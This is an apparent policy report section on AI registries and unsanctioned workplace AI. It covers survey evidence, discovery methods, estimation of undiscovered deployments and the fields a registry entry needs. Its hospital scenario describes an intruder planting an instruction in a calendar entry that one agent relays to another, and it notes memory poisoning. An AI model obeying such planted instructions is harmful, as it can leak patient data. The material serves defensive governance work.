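AI registries generally describe a system's purpose and provider, but seldom its connections to data sources and models. The exceptions are the UK and Dutch records, which can show where a system's data comes from, and the Chinese filings, which can show which model an application calls. The EU's DORA register is not an AI registry, but it should also list the contracts under which banks and insurers buy access to model APIs. *Law at the Speed of AI* goes further and proposes registering data alongside AI systems.

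None of the existing registries has a field for permissions. Suppose a US agency had an agent like the wholesaler's, which at first only drafted payments for a clerk to approve. If the agency then let it send up to $5,000 on its own, the name, vendor, start date and training data in its registry entry would stay the same. A careful official might revise the description of the agent's outputs, but the form has no field for spending limits or bank account access. The UK template has more room for such details but no separate fields for them, so a search of the records could not reliably find every tool authorized to spend money.

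What the registries record and leave out partly reflects their purpose. In its *2025 Federal Agency AI Use Case Inventory*, OMB presents the collection as a way to provide "transparency into how Federal agencies are using AI technology". According to the AI Act's recitals, the EU database is meant to help the Commission and national authorities with their work and to increase transparency towards the public. Someone refused a benefit wants to know whether AI played a part and how to appeal. She has little use for a list of service accounts, and publishing one would help attackers.

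That reasoning explains why the public entries omit connections, but not why the confidential ones do too. OMB receives the same fields that agencies later publish, along with any details they withhold from publication. The secure section of the EU database will hold less about each system than the public section does, because providers of law-enforcement and migration systems may omit the description of inputs and operating logic. In both cases, the designers used secrecy to limit who can read an entry, not to collect more sensitive information.

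Some of the missing information is in providers' own files. Under Annex IV of the AI Act, providers of high-risk systems must document how a system interacts with outside hardware and software, including other AI systems. They keep this documentation and show it to regulators on request. But it describes the product as designed, and a customer may later connect the product to a mailbox or payment service the provider doesn't know about.

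## Would a mandatory registry expose unsanctioned AI?

An organisation can register only the AI it knows about. Researchers have mostly measured unsanctioned AI by asking workers whether they use it, which gives an estimate of users rather than deployments. These surveys still suggest that a registry compiled from official projects would leave out a great deal of AI.

### How much unsanctioned AI is there?

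Some of the best evidence comes from Denmark. For *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) surveyed workers in late 2024 with the help of the national statistics office. They received answers from 25,000 people at 7,000 workplaces, in 11 occupations where chatbots are particularly useful, such as accountancy, software development and teaching. At workplaces that neither encouraged chatbot use nor provided tools or training, about 40 per cent of workers had used a chatbot for work, and roughly 7 per cent did so every day.

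Not all of that use broke a rule. *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, RFBerlin's summary of the same research, reports that 43 per cent of workers had employers who encouraged chatbots, 21 per cent had employers who allowed them, and only 6 per cent worked under a ban. The other 30 per cent presumably had no clear policy or did not know of one. In *General practitioners' adoption of generative artificial intelligence in clinical practice*, a survey of 1,005 British family doctors (GPs) in January 2025, a quarter used generative AI in their clinical work. Some 85 per cent said their employer had not encouraged it in the past year, but only 3 per cent said their employer had prohibited it. The GPs belonged to a marketing platform's panel and may not be typical. AI that an employer has neither approved nor forbidden is still unsanctioned, and its use is probably more common than use that breaks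 a ban.

The University of Melbourne and KPMG's *Trust, attitudes and use of AI* (2025) surveyed more than 32,000 workers in 47 countries, and 58 per cent of employees said they intentionally used AI at work, according to Melbourne Business School's *Media and Events* page. Forty-four per cent admitted using AI in ways that broke their employer's policies, and 61 per cent had avoided revealing that they used it, according to Canale and Soulis's *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026). The 44 per cent could include people who misused an approved tool, for example by giving it confidential files.

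Figures from commercial surveys vary more widely. Microsoft, which sells both AI tools and software for detecting them, commissioned a survey of 2,003 UK employees in October 2025. It found that 71 per cent had used AI tools their employer had not approved, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Warns Shadow AI Creates New Security Risks*. The computer maker Lenovo surveyed 6,000 employees of large organisations and found that between a fifth and a third were using AI outside the IT department's control, according to Help Net Security's *Shadow AI risks deepen as 31% of users get no employer training*. Differences in the survey questions probably explain much of the gap. Someone who tried an unapproved chatbot once in 2023 could count towards Microsoft's figure but not towards Lenovo's, which describes current use.

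In August 2026 Reco, a company that sells AI security software, announced that 80 per cent of AI tools in large companies operate without oversight from IT. It also estimated that smaller businesses have 414 unsanctioned tools per 1,000 employees, as Muncaster (2026) reports in *Four in Five AI Tools Run with No IT Oversight, Research Finds*. Reco's data came from its own platform, so they describe companies that use its product and may not represent others. Unlike survey data, however, they do not depend on workers' honesty.

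Reco's percentage is also a share of tools, so it is a poor measure of how much people use them. Suppose a company gives 1,000 employees an approved assistant, and four of them each try a different unapproved one. Four of the company's five AI tools, or 80 per cent, are then unsanctioned, although nearly everyone uses the approved one.

Most surveys cover chatbots, and there is less evidence about agents. Canale and Soulis cite a security vendor that examined the working environments of nearly 10,000 developers and found that about half had installed at least one MCP server, which gives an agent access to tools or data. Some of these servers were missing from the company's central inventory. The vendor also estimates that security teams see about a third of their organisation's AI, but it based the estimate on customers who had bought its discovery product.

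Canale and Soulis argue that agents could also add to the number of unapproved tools on their own, because they write scripts, install tools and sometimes build other agents. In their model, a company retires a share δ of its unapproved tools each month. A share φ of the tools can create new ones, and each of these creates σ more a month. A company with X tools therefore loses δX and gains σφX, plus whatever its employees add, so the total grows exponentially whenever σφ is larger than δ. In their illustration, σφ is 0.10. The total grows exponentially at a company that retires 5 per cent of its tools a month, while a company that retires 15 per cent ends up with a steady ten per employee. They chose these values to show the mechanism, and they know of no measurement of σ. A company cannot deliberately retire a tool it has not found, so in their model discovery affects how fast unsanctioned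 AI spreads as well as how much of it appears in a registry.

### Why asking people is not enough

Even an honest declaration will omit AI that the declarer does not know about, as happened at the IRS with ID.me. The European survey of workers used in *From Exposure to Adoption* (2026) has the same limitation, since it can record only the AI they notice and not AI in background processes. Its adoption rates still correlated strongly (0.86) with the share of businesses using AI across industries and countries. Declarations may therefore be good enough to show which industries use a lot of AI, but accurate averages are little help to a registry, which has to identify individual deployments.

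People also hide AI that they know they are using. For *Underreporting of AI use* (2026), Ling, Kale and Imas asked 338 university students about their own and their peers' AI use. About 60 per cent said they used AI, but the students estimated that about 90 per cent of their peers did, according to the University of Chicago. Both figures describe the same student body, so they should roughly agree. In a follow-up survey, students attributed the gap largely to shame and the fear of seeming incompetent. As KQED points out, students may also have overestimated their peers' use, so under-reporting could be well below 30 percentage points.

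Some workers have more than their reputation to lose if their unsanctioned AI use is exposed. *"Game Changer" or "Overenthusiastic Drunk Acquaintance"?* (2025) reports interviews with blind and low-vision software professionals, some of whom relied on AI to keep up with sighted colleagues. Three whose employers had banned it used it on their own laptops. Another, who sometimes supervised colleagues, had "turned a blind eye" to their AI use when it seemed to improve their work.

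Managers' behaviour matters because they would probably complete the declarations. According to Help Net Security's *Turns out the C-suite loves shadow AI*, a survey by the IT company TrustedTech found that 65 per cent of decision-makers used unapproved AI, compared with 31 per cent of more junior staff. The news site Cybernews surveyed 1,003 US workers in August 2025 and found that 59 per cent used unapproved AI tools. MarketingProfs reports that 57 per cent said their direct manager knew about and supported their use. If these answers are accurate and line managers were willing to admit what they had tolerated, a form sent to them could reveal much more than one sent to the IT department.

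### What each kind of search can see

Discovery does not depend on anyone reporting honestly. But companies keep most of the relevant records for other reasons, such as billing and troubleshooting, and each source shows only part of a deployment.

A search for unsanctioned AI might start with network traffic, since a company's web gateway can log connections to model APIs and other AI services by matching them against a catalogue. According to Canale and Soulis, Microsoft's catalogue lists more than 31,000 cloud applications, but the product cannot discover applications missing from it. The log can show that a computer contacted a model provider, but not which program made the request, so it cannot distinguish between approved and unapproved programs that call the same provider. The gateway also misses models that run on the computer itself, and laptops outside the company's network unless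 they run the gateway's software. If another company passes the requests on to the model provider, the log may show only the intermediary.

Encryption hides the content of this traffic, but the size and timing of the messages still reveal a lot. Canale and Soulis describe AgentPrint, a method that identifies particular agents from encrypted traffic. It achieved an F1 score of 0.866, where 1 means no missed agents and no false alarms. Another research team used encrypted traffic to infer the topic of 53 per cent of an AI assistant's responses. An employer that used such methods to compile an inventory could also learn what its staff were discussing.

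Sign-in records and permission grants are the best way to find connections. When an employee lets an AI scheduling tool read her work calendar, she usually clicks through a consent screen, and the company's identity system records the tool, the person and the permissions. An administrator can then list every outside application that can read company mail. Reco's chief executive, Ofer Klein, told Muncaster that such grants can let agents expose data or take actions that no owner approved.

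These records will not show a chatbot that an employee opens under a private login, because it never uses a company account. An AI feature in approved software may use permissions the software already has, leaving no new grant to find. The records also may not distinguish AI from other programs. *Who Governs the Machine?* puts the ratio of machine identities, such as service accounts and API tokens, to human ones at more than 80 to 1. At that ratio, a company with 1,000 employees would have over 80,000 machine identities to sort through.

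Searching the software on devices can reveal who is using an agent and on which computer. Microsoft (2026) offers a preview service that looks for seven agents, including ChatGPT Desktop and Claude Desktop, and counts the devices and people using each. The service requires one of Microsoft's enterprise licences, its security software on each device, and Windows computers enrolled in its management system, so a small clinic might be unable to use it. It would also miss a script written by an employee, because it searches for a fixed list of products.

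Canale and Soulis built an open-source program, Agent Detector, to find home-made agents as well as commercial ones. One of its main rules looks for software that contacts a known AI service and also runs commands on the computer. They tested it on 12 artificial agents and nine ordinary tasks, repeating every test five times. The program detected all 12 agents in most runs and raised no false alarms. Two simpler rules, which considered only how programs behaved, each flagged four of the nine ordinary tasks, including a routine software installation. A script that fetches data and runs commands can behave exactly like an agent, so a rule also has to consider which service the software contacts.

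Canale and Soulis ran the tests on one computer, mostly within seconds of an agent starting, and they had corrected Agent Detector after it failed some of the same tests. It did worse under more realistic conditions. It found an agent that worked intermittently in 15 of 40 scans made at random moments, and it missed an agent that had finished before the scan. BOD 23-01's weekly searches would also miss an agent that had finished. No program on company laptops can detect what employees do on their own phones.

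A law that required device searches would in effect require workplace monitoring. Agent Detector does not read prompts or files, but Canale and Soulis acknowledge that hourly scans build up a timeline of when a person works with an agent. In France, a business with at least 50 employees must inform and consult its works council before introducing technology that can monitor staff.

Cloud logs and bills can expose AI that runs on rented servers. Large cloud platforms resell access to models, so a monthly bill may include a charge for a model that no project has declared, and the logs may show which account sent the requests. An unexplained charge is a good reason to investigate, but it does not show what the model was doing. If several programs share an account, their costs may appear on one line. The company will not receive a bill for an account that an employee opened privately.

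Code repositories, where programmers store their work, often show most clearly what a deployment is for. A search can find the software kits that programs use to call language models, which Canale and Soulis report are present in more than 1.1 million public repositories. It can also find lists of an agent's tools stored with a project, where Agent Detector does not look. But code does not prove that anyone ran it. The search will also miss agents that staff built with low-code tools, although the platform's administrator may be able to list those.

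Purchasing records identify the supplier, the price and usually the department that ordered the tool, but they reveal little about free tools or subscriptions that employees pay for themselves. Fortune (2025) reported on an MIT study in which 40 per cent of companies had bought official subscriptions to language models, while employees at more than 90 per cent regularly used personal AI tools for work. At least half of the companies therefore had no official subscription but had staff who used AI for work. The researchers interviewed representatives of 52 organisations and surveyed 153 senior leaders, so the percentages are rough. Contracts can also describe a service without mentioning AI, as the IRS's procurement officials warned.

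Model providers' customer records could fill some of these gaps. A provider knows which accounts pay it, how heavily they use its models and, in many cases, which email addresses they registered with. It could tell a hospital about accounts under the hospital's email domain that were unknown to its IT department. But it would have no reason to connect a doctor's private subscription with the hospital, and if the hospital used a vendor's app, the provider might know only the vendor. It would also have no usage records for a freely available model the hospital ran on its own machines. Requiring providers by law to report their customers would raise separate questions about who should hold the data.

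### Estimating what nobody has found

The overlap between a list of declared systems and a list of discovered ones can indicate how many systems are on neither. Ecologists estimate fish populations in a similar way. They mark and release one catch, then check what share of a second catch is marked.

Suppose a hospital's staff declare 120 AI deployments, a search discovers 200, and 60 appear on both lists. The search found half of the declared deployments. If it was equally good at finding undeclared ones, the 200 it found must be half of the total, which is therefore 400:

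N = 120 × 200 / 60 = 400

Together the lists contain 120 + 200 − 60 = 260 different deployments, which leaves an estimated 140 that neither method found. The declared list therefore covers an estimated 30 per cent of deployments, and the two lists combined cover 65 per cent. By the usual formula, chance alone gives the estimated total of 400 a 95 per cent range of about 340 to 460.

The calculation assumes that the two methods are independent, meaning that a declared deployment is no more likely to be discovered than an undeclared one. This is unlikely in practice, because an official project with a budget, a manager and its own server is easy to remember and find, while an agent that somebody built in an afternoon may be neither. The easy cases then appear on both lists, which makes the search look more thorough than it is and the estimated total too low.

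The table shows how large the error can be. It divides a hospital's deployments into those that are well documented and those that are not. The search finds 60 per cent of the first group and 20 per cent of the second, whether or not anyone has declared them, so the methods are independent within each group.

| | Actual number | Declared | Discovered | On both lists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well documented | 200 | 90 | 120 | 54 |
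| Poorly documented | 400 | 30 | 80 | 6 |
| All deployments | 600 | 120 | 200 | 60 |

The bottom row has the same declared, discovered and shared counts as before, so the formula again gives 400 deployments, 140 of them unseen. There are actually 600, 340 of them unseen. Applying the formula to each group separately gives the correct totals, 200 and 400. A real hospital could try this by sorting its deployments by department or type, but the estimate for the second group would depend on only six matches. Four matches would give an estimate of 600, and eight would give 300.

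Other mistakes push the estimate up. If staff declare a "discharge letter assistant" and the search finds only a server name, nobody may realise that they are the same deployment. If the hospital recognised only 45 of the 60 matches, it would estimate a total of 533. The estimate would also be too high if investigators skipped systems that staff had already declared, because the overlap would be artificially small.

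The formula leaves out deployments that have no chance of appearing on either list, such as a chatbot that a nurse uses secretly on her own phone. A hospital that had matched its lists carefully should therefore usually treat the result as a minimum. The US Department of Agriculture lacked even a minimum for its list, which could not be verified. A regulator could require organisations to report both counts and the overlap, which would at least show which ones had only asked their staff.

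### Do penalties encourage reporting or concealment?

The argument for penalties is that many organisations will not look for unsanctioned AI unless they have to. Canale and Soulis cite an IBM study of breached organisations, in which only 37 per cent had policies to manage AI or detect unsanctioned use. A fine would give executives a reason to pay for searches and to ask departments awkward questions.

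Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) advises employers not to reprimand staff responsible for unapproved technology, because their colleagues will then be reluctant to admit to similar practices and the organisation will know even less than before. The NCSC believes that most unapproved technology comes from people trying to do their jobs, often without realising the risk.

A law could impose penalties without punishing the staff who report unregistered AI, because the organisation would pay the fine. But if a company were fined for every unregistered deployment that came to light, a thorough search would be expensive and managers might prefer not to know. A fine for failing to search, with a grace period for registering whatever the search found, would give them a better reason to look. Employers would still have to avoid passing the pressure on to individual workers.

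Evidence from workplace bans is mixed. Humlum and Vestergaard (2024), in *The Adoption of ChatGPT*, surveyed 100,000 Danish workers and found that employers' restrictions often held them back from using it, so bans probably reduce use. The interviews with blind and low-vision programmers show that bans can also move some of the remaining use to places employers cannot see. Canale and Soulis cite a mathematical model in which prohibition left almost as much risk as the baseline approach, though that result depends on the model's assumptions.

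Approved alternatives seem more promising, but researchers have not shown that they replace unapproved tools. In Humlum and Vestergaard's 2024 survey round, 93 per cent of workers had used chatbots where employers encouraged it and provided their own tools and training, more than double the rate at workplaces that did nothing. Much of the extra use was probably on tools the employer could monitor. In the Melbourne study, however, 70 per cent of employees who used AI at work used free public tools and 42 per cent used tools from their employer, so at least 12 per cent used both. Many employers have yet to try this approach. In a May 2026 survey of 1,020 employees, 52 per cent said their employer supplied no AI tools or only free ones, according to HRD's *Unsanctioned AI use outpaces employer guidance, data shows*.

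An amnesty would let staff report unsanctioned AI without punishment for a limited time. No one seems to have published an evaluation of one for AI. Similarly, American pilots can usually avoid a penalty for unintentional violations if they promptly report them to a system run by NASA. But NASA removes identifying details from the reports, whereas an AI registry needs to name an accountable owner.

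Anonymity may be important to such schemes. Petersson, Irgang and colleagues (2026), in *Shadow AI in Swedish Health Care*, analysed anonymous answers from 357 doctors who used AI. The researchers had asked general questions about AI at work, but doctors unexpectedly volunteered that they used unauthorised tools, mostly ChatGPT on personal accounts and private devices. Some had used it to suggest diagnoses. The sample excluded doctors who did not use AI, so it cannot show how common this is. Doctors might have been less frank if they had had to give their names. An employer could take confidential reports from staff and then appoint a manager as the accountable owner, so the registry would not have to name the person who came forward.

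Even a generous amnesty from discipline would not remove the embarrassment that Ling, Kale and Imas describe. According to Jersey Finance's *Global Study*, only 40 per cent of people in the Melbourne study said their workplace had a policy or guidance on generative AI. Many of those who concealed their use were therefore probably not breaking a written rule, but they may have worried about looking lazy or replaceable.

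Canale and Soulis suggest telling people about the rules when they use an agent. The program Agent Detector shows them a notice that lists the approved tools and asks them to acknowledge it, but does not block anything. This should help people who do not know that a policy exists. They tested how well the program detects agents but not whether the notice changes behavior, so the notice's effect on reporting is unknown.

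### Which uses would come to light?

If a registry law required organisations to search for AI systems as well as ask about them, their chance of finding a deployment would depend mainly on whether it touched systems they controlled. The table assumes a competent search using all the sources above, which many small organisations could not afford.

| Unsanctioned use | Would the search probably reveal it? | Most useful evidence |
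|---|---|---|
| A program on a company server calls a model API | Yes | Cloud logs, code and network traffic |
| An outside AI tool has permission to read company mail or files | Yes | Permission grants |
| An employee builds an agent on the company's low-code platform | Yes | The platform's own records |
| A well-known agent runs on a managed laptop | Yes | Software on the device |
| A home-made agent runs on a managed laptop | Sometimes | Software on the device and network traffic |
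| A supplier adds an AI feature to approved software | Only if the supplier discloses it | Contracts and notices from the supplier |
| An employee uses a personal chatbot account on a company laptop | The connection, but not the purpose | Network traffic |
| An employee uses a personal account on her own phone | No | None that the employer holds |

The search would work best on deployments connected to company systems, because these usually need a credential, a server or granted permission. They are also the ones that can delete a database or send a payment. A registry backed by discovery could therefore miss most private chatbot use and still capture many systems that can take damaging actions. Home-made agents would be the main exception, since they can run with all of an employee's access and leave little trace of their own.

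Private chatbot use mainly threatens confidentiality. Canale and Soulis recount that Samsung banned generative AI tools in 2023 after discovering that employees had uploaded sensitive source code to a public chatbot. A registry would be unlikely to reveal the same behaviour on an employee's own phone. Approved tools and clear rules would probably do more to reduce it than requiring registration.

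## What must a registry entry contain to be useful?

Once an organisation has found a deployment, it has to decide what to record about it. The best guide is what staff would need to know during an incident, such as the theft of a credential or the discovery of a fault in a model. They would usually have five questions:

- Which deployments use this model version or connector?
- What data can those deployments read?
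- What can they change?
- Who can stop them?
- Which credentials must we revoke?

HHS's four proposed fields (identification, version, accountable person and location) would help staff find a deployment and call someone about it, but staff would not learn from them what the deployment can read or change through its connectors. A connector is software that one or more AI systems use to reach a tool or data source, such as a hospital's calendar.

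### The fields and the questions behind them

Answering all five questions takes two kinds of record. Each deployment has one entry, which describes the deployment itself, and a separate connection record for each of its connections.

| Field in the entry | Question that would go unanswered without it |
|---|---|
| Identifier | Is the "scheduling assistant" in this alert the same one we have on file? |
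| Accountable owner | Who decides whether to switch it off, and who answers for what it did? |
| Purpose | What work stops if we switch it off, and is it doing something it was never meant to do? |
| Model and version | Does the fault announced this morning affect it? |
| Provider | Which company do we call, and what else fails if that company's service goes down? |
| Status | Is it running, suspended or retired? |
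| Last confirmed date | How likely is the rest of the entry to be true today? |

| Field in the connection record | Question that would go unanswered without it |
|---|---|
| Source | Which deployments use the compromised connector? |
| Target | What could an intruder reach from this deployment? |
| Permission | Can it only read, or can it also change, delete, send or pay? |
| Class of data | Do we have to notify patients or a regulator? |
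| Credential | What do we revoke, and what else will stop working when we do? |
| Approval | Who allowed this link, and must a person confirm each action? |
| Last use | Was the link active after the intruder got in, and does anyone still need it? |

The credential field should contain a name or number for the credential and never the secret itself. Otherwise anyone who stole the registry could log in to everything in it.

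"Owner" can mean two different jobs. In Entra Agent ID, Microsoft's directory of agents' accounts, a "sponsor" is accountable for an agent's purpose and access, while an "owner" is a technical administrator. Microsoft requires at least one sponsor for each agent identity and makes technical owners optional. The accountable owner in the table corresponds to Microsoft's sponsor. A sponsor may not know how to shut an agent down, so the contact details should also include someone who does and can be reached at any hour. If nobody answers, the security team can use the connection records to revoke the agent's credentials.

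Other proposals would require more. *The Integrator Advantage* (2026), on small and medium-sized companies, describes a 14-part "minimal" governance set that includes an agent register, separate business and technical owners, a kill switch and rules for human review. Dutta and Moharir (2026), in *AgentRiskBOM*, propose a bill of materials for agents, a structured list of what an agent is made of and what it may do. Its ten groups of fields cover items such as the agent's prompts, memory, logs and limits on running code.

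Much of that detail is more useful for deciding whether to approve an agent than for the first hour of an incident. Memory is an exception, because an intruder who plants an instruction in an agent's long-term memory may still influence the agent after staff have repaired the connector. Staff can cover this without adding a field to the minimum entry by treating the memory store as a target with its own connection record.

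### Why connections belong in a graph

In mathematics, a graph is a set of points joined by links. Here the points are deployments, connectors, tools and data stores, and each connection record is a link from a source to a target. An organisation can keep the graph in an ordinary spreadsheet, with one row for each link.

The alternative is to add a "tools used" box to each entry. That would show what one deployment uses, but staff would struggle to follow a chain in which one agent calls a second agent that can open a database. With separate links, they can start from any point and work in either direction. To find everything a deployment could reach, they begin with a set R₀ that contains only that deployment and repeat one step:

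Rₖ₊₁ = Rₖ plus every target of a link whose source is in Rₖ

They stop when a step adds nothing new. To find everything that depends on a connector, they run the same procedure backwards, adding sources instead of targets.

One practitioner whom Elsayed and Jones interviewed asked for almost exactly this, a picture of what an application can do directly and what it could reach through second- and third-degree connections. Dutta and Moharir drew such a graph for AutoGPT, the agent with the highest risk score in their sample. It links the agent to its tools, the outside systems those tools affect, the audit log and the human who approves actions.

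The result overstates reach when an agent can ask another agent for only a few things. For example, being able to request a clinic's opening hours does not give an agent access to the clinic's patient records. The result also understates reach when links are missing. If an organisation has recorded 90 per cent of its links, and the gaps are random, the chance that a three-link chain is fully recorded is 0.9³, or about 73 per cent.

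### A compromised calendar connector

Suppose a hospital has six AI deployments. On Monday its security officer learns that an intruder has controlled the shared calendar connector since Saturday. A plain list gives her each deployment's model, provider and status, along with the following.

| Deployment | Purpose | Accountable owner |
|---|---|---|
| Appointment agent | Books, moves and cancels appointments | Head of outpatients |
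| Bed planner | Forecasts how many beds will be free | Head of operations |
| Referral agent | Prepares and sends referral letters | Referrals manager |
| Note-taking tool | Drafts notes of consultations | Medical director |
| Discharge-letter assistant | Drafts letters to family doctors | Chief nurse |
| Stock agent | Reorders medicines | Chief pharmacist |

She can guess that the appointment agent uses the calendar. The bed planner uses it too, to get planned admissions, but she can't tell that from the list. She could phone all six owners, but the medical director may not know which connectors the note-taking tool uses. She could also switch everything off, but then a calendar fault would stop the hospital from reordering medicines.

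Suppose the hospital also keeps connection records, six of which are relevant here. The approval column shows only whether a person must confirm each action.

| Source | Target | Permission | Class of data | Credential | Approval | Last use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appointment agent | Calendar connector | Read and write | Names and appointment times | Key 1 | No | Monday |
| Bed planner | Calendar connector | Read | Planned admissions | Key 2 | No | Friday |
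| Calendar connector | Hospital calendar | Read and write | All appointments | Key 3 | No | Monday |
| Appointment agent | Referral agent | Send requests | Names and reasons for visits | Key 4 | No | Monday |
| Referral agent | Patient records | Read | Full medical histories | Key 5 | No | Monday |
| Referral agent | Hospital mail | Send | Referral letters | Key 6 | Yes, by a clerk | Monday |

The security officer first looks for the connector among the targets and finds two deployments that use it, the appointment agent and the bed planner. The bed planner last used it on Friday, before the intruder arrived, so the planner has probably not taken in anything harmful. She then looks for the connector among the sources and finds that it can read and change every appointment in the hospital, so the intruder could too.

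Next she follows the appointment agent's other link, which leads to the referral agent and from there to full medical histories. The referral agent has never used the calendar, so its owner would have had no reason to report it. But the intruder could have hidden an instruction in a calendar entry, and the appointment agent could have passed it to the referral agent as an ordinary request.

The approval column is somewhat reassuring because a clerk checks every letter before the referral agent sends it. But if the referral agent put details from a patient's record in its reply, the appointment agent could have copied them into the calendar without any clerk checking, and the intruder could read them there. The officer therefore has to look for strange letters and for medical details in calendar entries.

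She revokes Keys 1, 2 and 3, which the connector held or received. She also suspends Key 4, which cuts the referral agent off from the appointment agent. Keys 5 and 6 never passed through the connector, so the referrals office can keep using its agent while she checks the logs. The other three deployments stay on. The referral agent can only read patient records, so it cannot have planted anything there for the discharge-letter assistant to read. If it could also write to them, she would have to treat the assistant as possibly compromised too.

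The connection records show what could have happened, but she needs logs to find out what did, and many agents keep poor ones. Dutta and Moharir scored 13 open-source agents on whether an investigator could reconstruct an incident. Coding agents scored highest, with an average of 34.6 out of 100.

### What counts as one entry

People would often disagree about how many deployments there are, though the hospital example assumed they agreed on six. Suppose a health group designs a reception agent, sets it up at 12 clinics, and starts a new copy for every phone call, about 50 a day at each clinic. The group has one model, one template and 12 deployments, and it starts about 600 copies a day, or 219,000 a year.

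An entry for the model would show that the group uses it, but not where. An entry for the template would be better, but it could not list the manager of each clinic or the calendar each agent can change. Entries for running copies would make the useful information hard to find among thousands of nearly identical records, most of them about software that stopped running long ago.

The deployment is the best unit for an entry because one person usually answers for it and staff can usually switch it off separately. Two uses of AI should have separate entries if they have different owners, purposes or permissions, or if someone might need to stop one but not the other. Under that rule, the IRS's code translator and coding chatbot would need two entries, as GAO wanted.

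The other levels are still useful. Microsoft's directory has a "blueprint" for each kind of agent and a separate identity for each agent made from it. In Microsoft's example, a company has one blueprint for a sales assistant and five agents made from it, each serving a different region or type of customer. An administrator can disable all five at once or withdraw a permission from all of them. A registry could similarly keep shared details in a template record, and each deployment's entry could point to that record.

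Agents that share a template may also share credentials. Microsoft's agent identities have no credentials of their own and log in with keys and certificates held by their blueprint. If someone stole one of those keys or certificates, the company would have to consider all five agents compromised, including any that nobody had reported as behaving oddly. The credential field would show which agents were affected, because the same reference would appear in all five entries.

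Personal assistants need an exception. If 300 employees each use a copy of the same approved assistant on their own mailbox, the permissions differ only in whose mail each copy can read. A single entry would be enough, with 300 connection records copied from the mail system.

Running copies should be recorded in logs, with each record giving the copy's own number, the identifier of its registry entry, and its start and end times. Because even weekly searches miss most agents that run for ten minutes, the software that starts a copy should write the record.

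### Agents that start other agents

*AgentHub* (Pautsch, Läufer and colleagues, 2025) notes that AI companies' development kits are beginning to let agents create sub-agents. A sub-agent may last for seconds or remain in use for months, so requiring entries for all agents would work badly, as would requiring none.

A reasonable rule would let the parent agent's entry cover a sub-agent that uses only the parent's permissions and stops when the parent's task ends. The parent's owner would be responsible for the sub-agent, and the log would show which agent started it. The sub-agent would need its own entry if it outlived the task, received a credential or permission the parent lacked, or began working for other people. Someone would have to agree to own it before it got that access.

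For example, a hospital's research agent might start ten sub-agents to each read and summarise ten articles. These sub-agents need no entries. But if one of them sets up a weekly search that emails the results to staff, it has become a new deployment and needs an entry.

*Who Governs the Machine?* treats every handover between agents as a possible gap in accountability. It describes a model called ARIA, which records each handover as a separate, cryptographically verifiable relationship in a graph. That would give investigators a fuller history than the rule above, but it would also create a great many records. It therefore seems better suited to logs, with the registry keeping only the links that last.

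Technical limits can make the rule easier to enforce. Microsoft blocks agents from receiving certain high-risk permissions in its directory, including permission to create new agent identities. An agent could presumably still start helper agents under its own identity, but it could not give them their own accounts without human approval.

### When the model changes behind its name

Model providers often sell access under names that refer to a fixed version and under aliases that refer to whichever version the provider currently recommends. A deployment that uses an alias can switch to a different model without any change to its own software, and a registry entry that contains only the alias would not show the change.

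A registry entry should include the model name the software requests, the exact version the provider reports, and the date of the last check. Many model APIs return a version with each response, so a program can compare it with the entry and record any difference. If the provider does not disclose the version, the entry should note this. Then, if a fault is found in some version of the model, staff would know to ask the provider whether the deployment is affected rather than wrongly assume it is not.

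When a registry entry changes, the old value matters as much as the new one. Suppose a provider announces in June that a version it offered from 3 to 17 March sometimes invented drug doses. If the hospital had overwritten its entries with each change, it would know which model each deployment uses in June but not which deployments used the faulty version in March. Pautsch and colleagues address a related problem with an append-only log, in which people can add events but not erase them. The log records when each version of an agent became active, deprecated, retired or revoked, and why. A registry could keep the history of its model field in the same way.

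A provider could still alter a model's safety filters or computing hardware without changing the version number. Pautsch and colleagues warn that agents with the same stated capabilities can come to behave differently for such reasons. The organisation could detect some of these changes by running the same test cases on the deployment every week and comparing the answers.

### What existing formats offer

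Several groups have written standard formats for describing agents or AI components. An organisation could copy information from descriptions in these formats into its registry, but none of the formats covers all the fields proposed here.

| Format | What one record describes | Accountable owner at the organisation using it | Model and version | Connections and permissions | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
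| MCP Registry | A public tool server | No | No | How to install or reach the server | Yes, with dates |
| A2A Agent Card | An agent that offers services | No | No | The agent's skills and how to log in to it | No |
| Entra Agent ID | An agent's account in one organisation | Yes, the sponsor | Not among the basic components | Permissions within Microsoft's system | Administrators can disable it |
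| NANDA AgentFacts | An agent that others can look up | No | No | Capabilities, addresses and login methods | Yes, through revocation |
| AgentHub | A published version of an agent | No | Through its list of dependencies | Permissions requested and dependencies | Yes, with history |
| SPDX 3.0 | Models, datasets and software | No | Yes | Components, but not access in use | No |
| CycloneDX | Models, software and services | No | Yes | Services called and classes of data | No |

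The MCP Registry would do little for the hospital. According to Model Context Protocol's *The MCP Registry*, it accepts only servers that the public can install or reach, so it would not include a calendar connector on a private network. In Anthropic's *MCP Subregistry Server*, an entry contains a name, description, version, code repository, installation details, web address, status and dates. Staff could use it to check whether a public connector had a newer version, but not to find out who was using the old one. An organisation can also run its own subregistry to control which servers its AI tools may use, which would give it a ready-made list of approved servers.

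An A2A Agent Card describes an agent to its customers. According to specification.website's *A2A agent cards*, the required fields include the agent's name, description, version, skills and addresses, while its provider and login methods are optional. The card deliberately leaves out the tools and data the agent itself uses. As Singh and colleagues explain, the protocol lets agents from different companies work together without revealing how they work inside. *Agentic AI Governance and Lifecycle Management in Healthcare* (2026) still considers the cards a useful basis for inventories, and they could at least supply the name, version and description.

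Entra Agent ID comes closest to covering the ownership, credentials and permissions that a registry entry needs. New agents inherit some permissions from their blueprint, and Microsoft lets an owner or sponsor request more on an agent's behalf. A registry could copy the granted permissions directly. But the directory only covers agents that have an identity in it, so it would probably miss one that ran under an employee's ordinary account or used a separate key for an outside service.

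NANDA is a project to help agents find and check one another across the internet. *Beyond DNS* (Raskar, Chari et al., 2025) proposes a decentralised index with records of no more than 120 bytes. Each record points to a longer document, called AgentFacts, that lists the agent's capabilities and addresses. Trusted organisations sign the claims in it, and some credentials expire in less than five minutes so that a bad agent cannot keep them for long. *Using the NANDA Index Architecture in Practice* (Wang, Raskar et al., 2025) proposes adding safety certificates, reputation scores and content warnings. A signature shows who made a claim and that nobody has altered it since, but not that the claim is true. For an AI registry, the more useful idea is to keep a small, stable record separate from details that change often.

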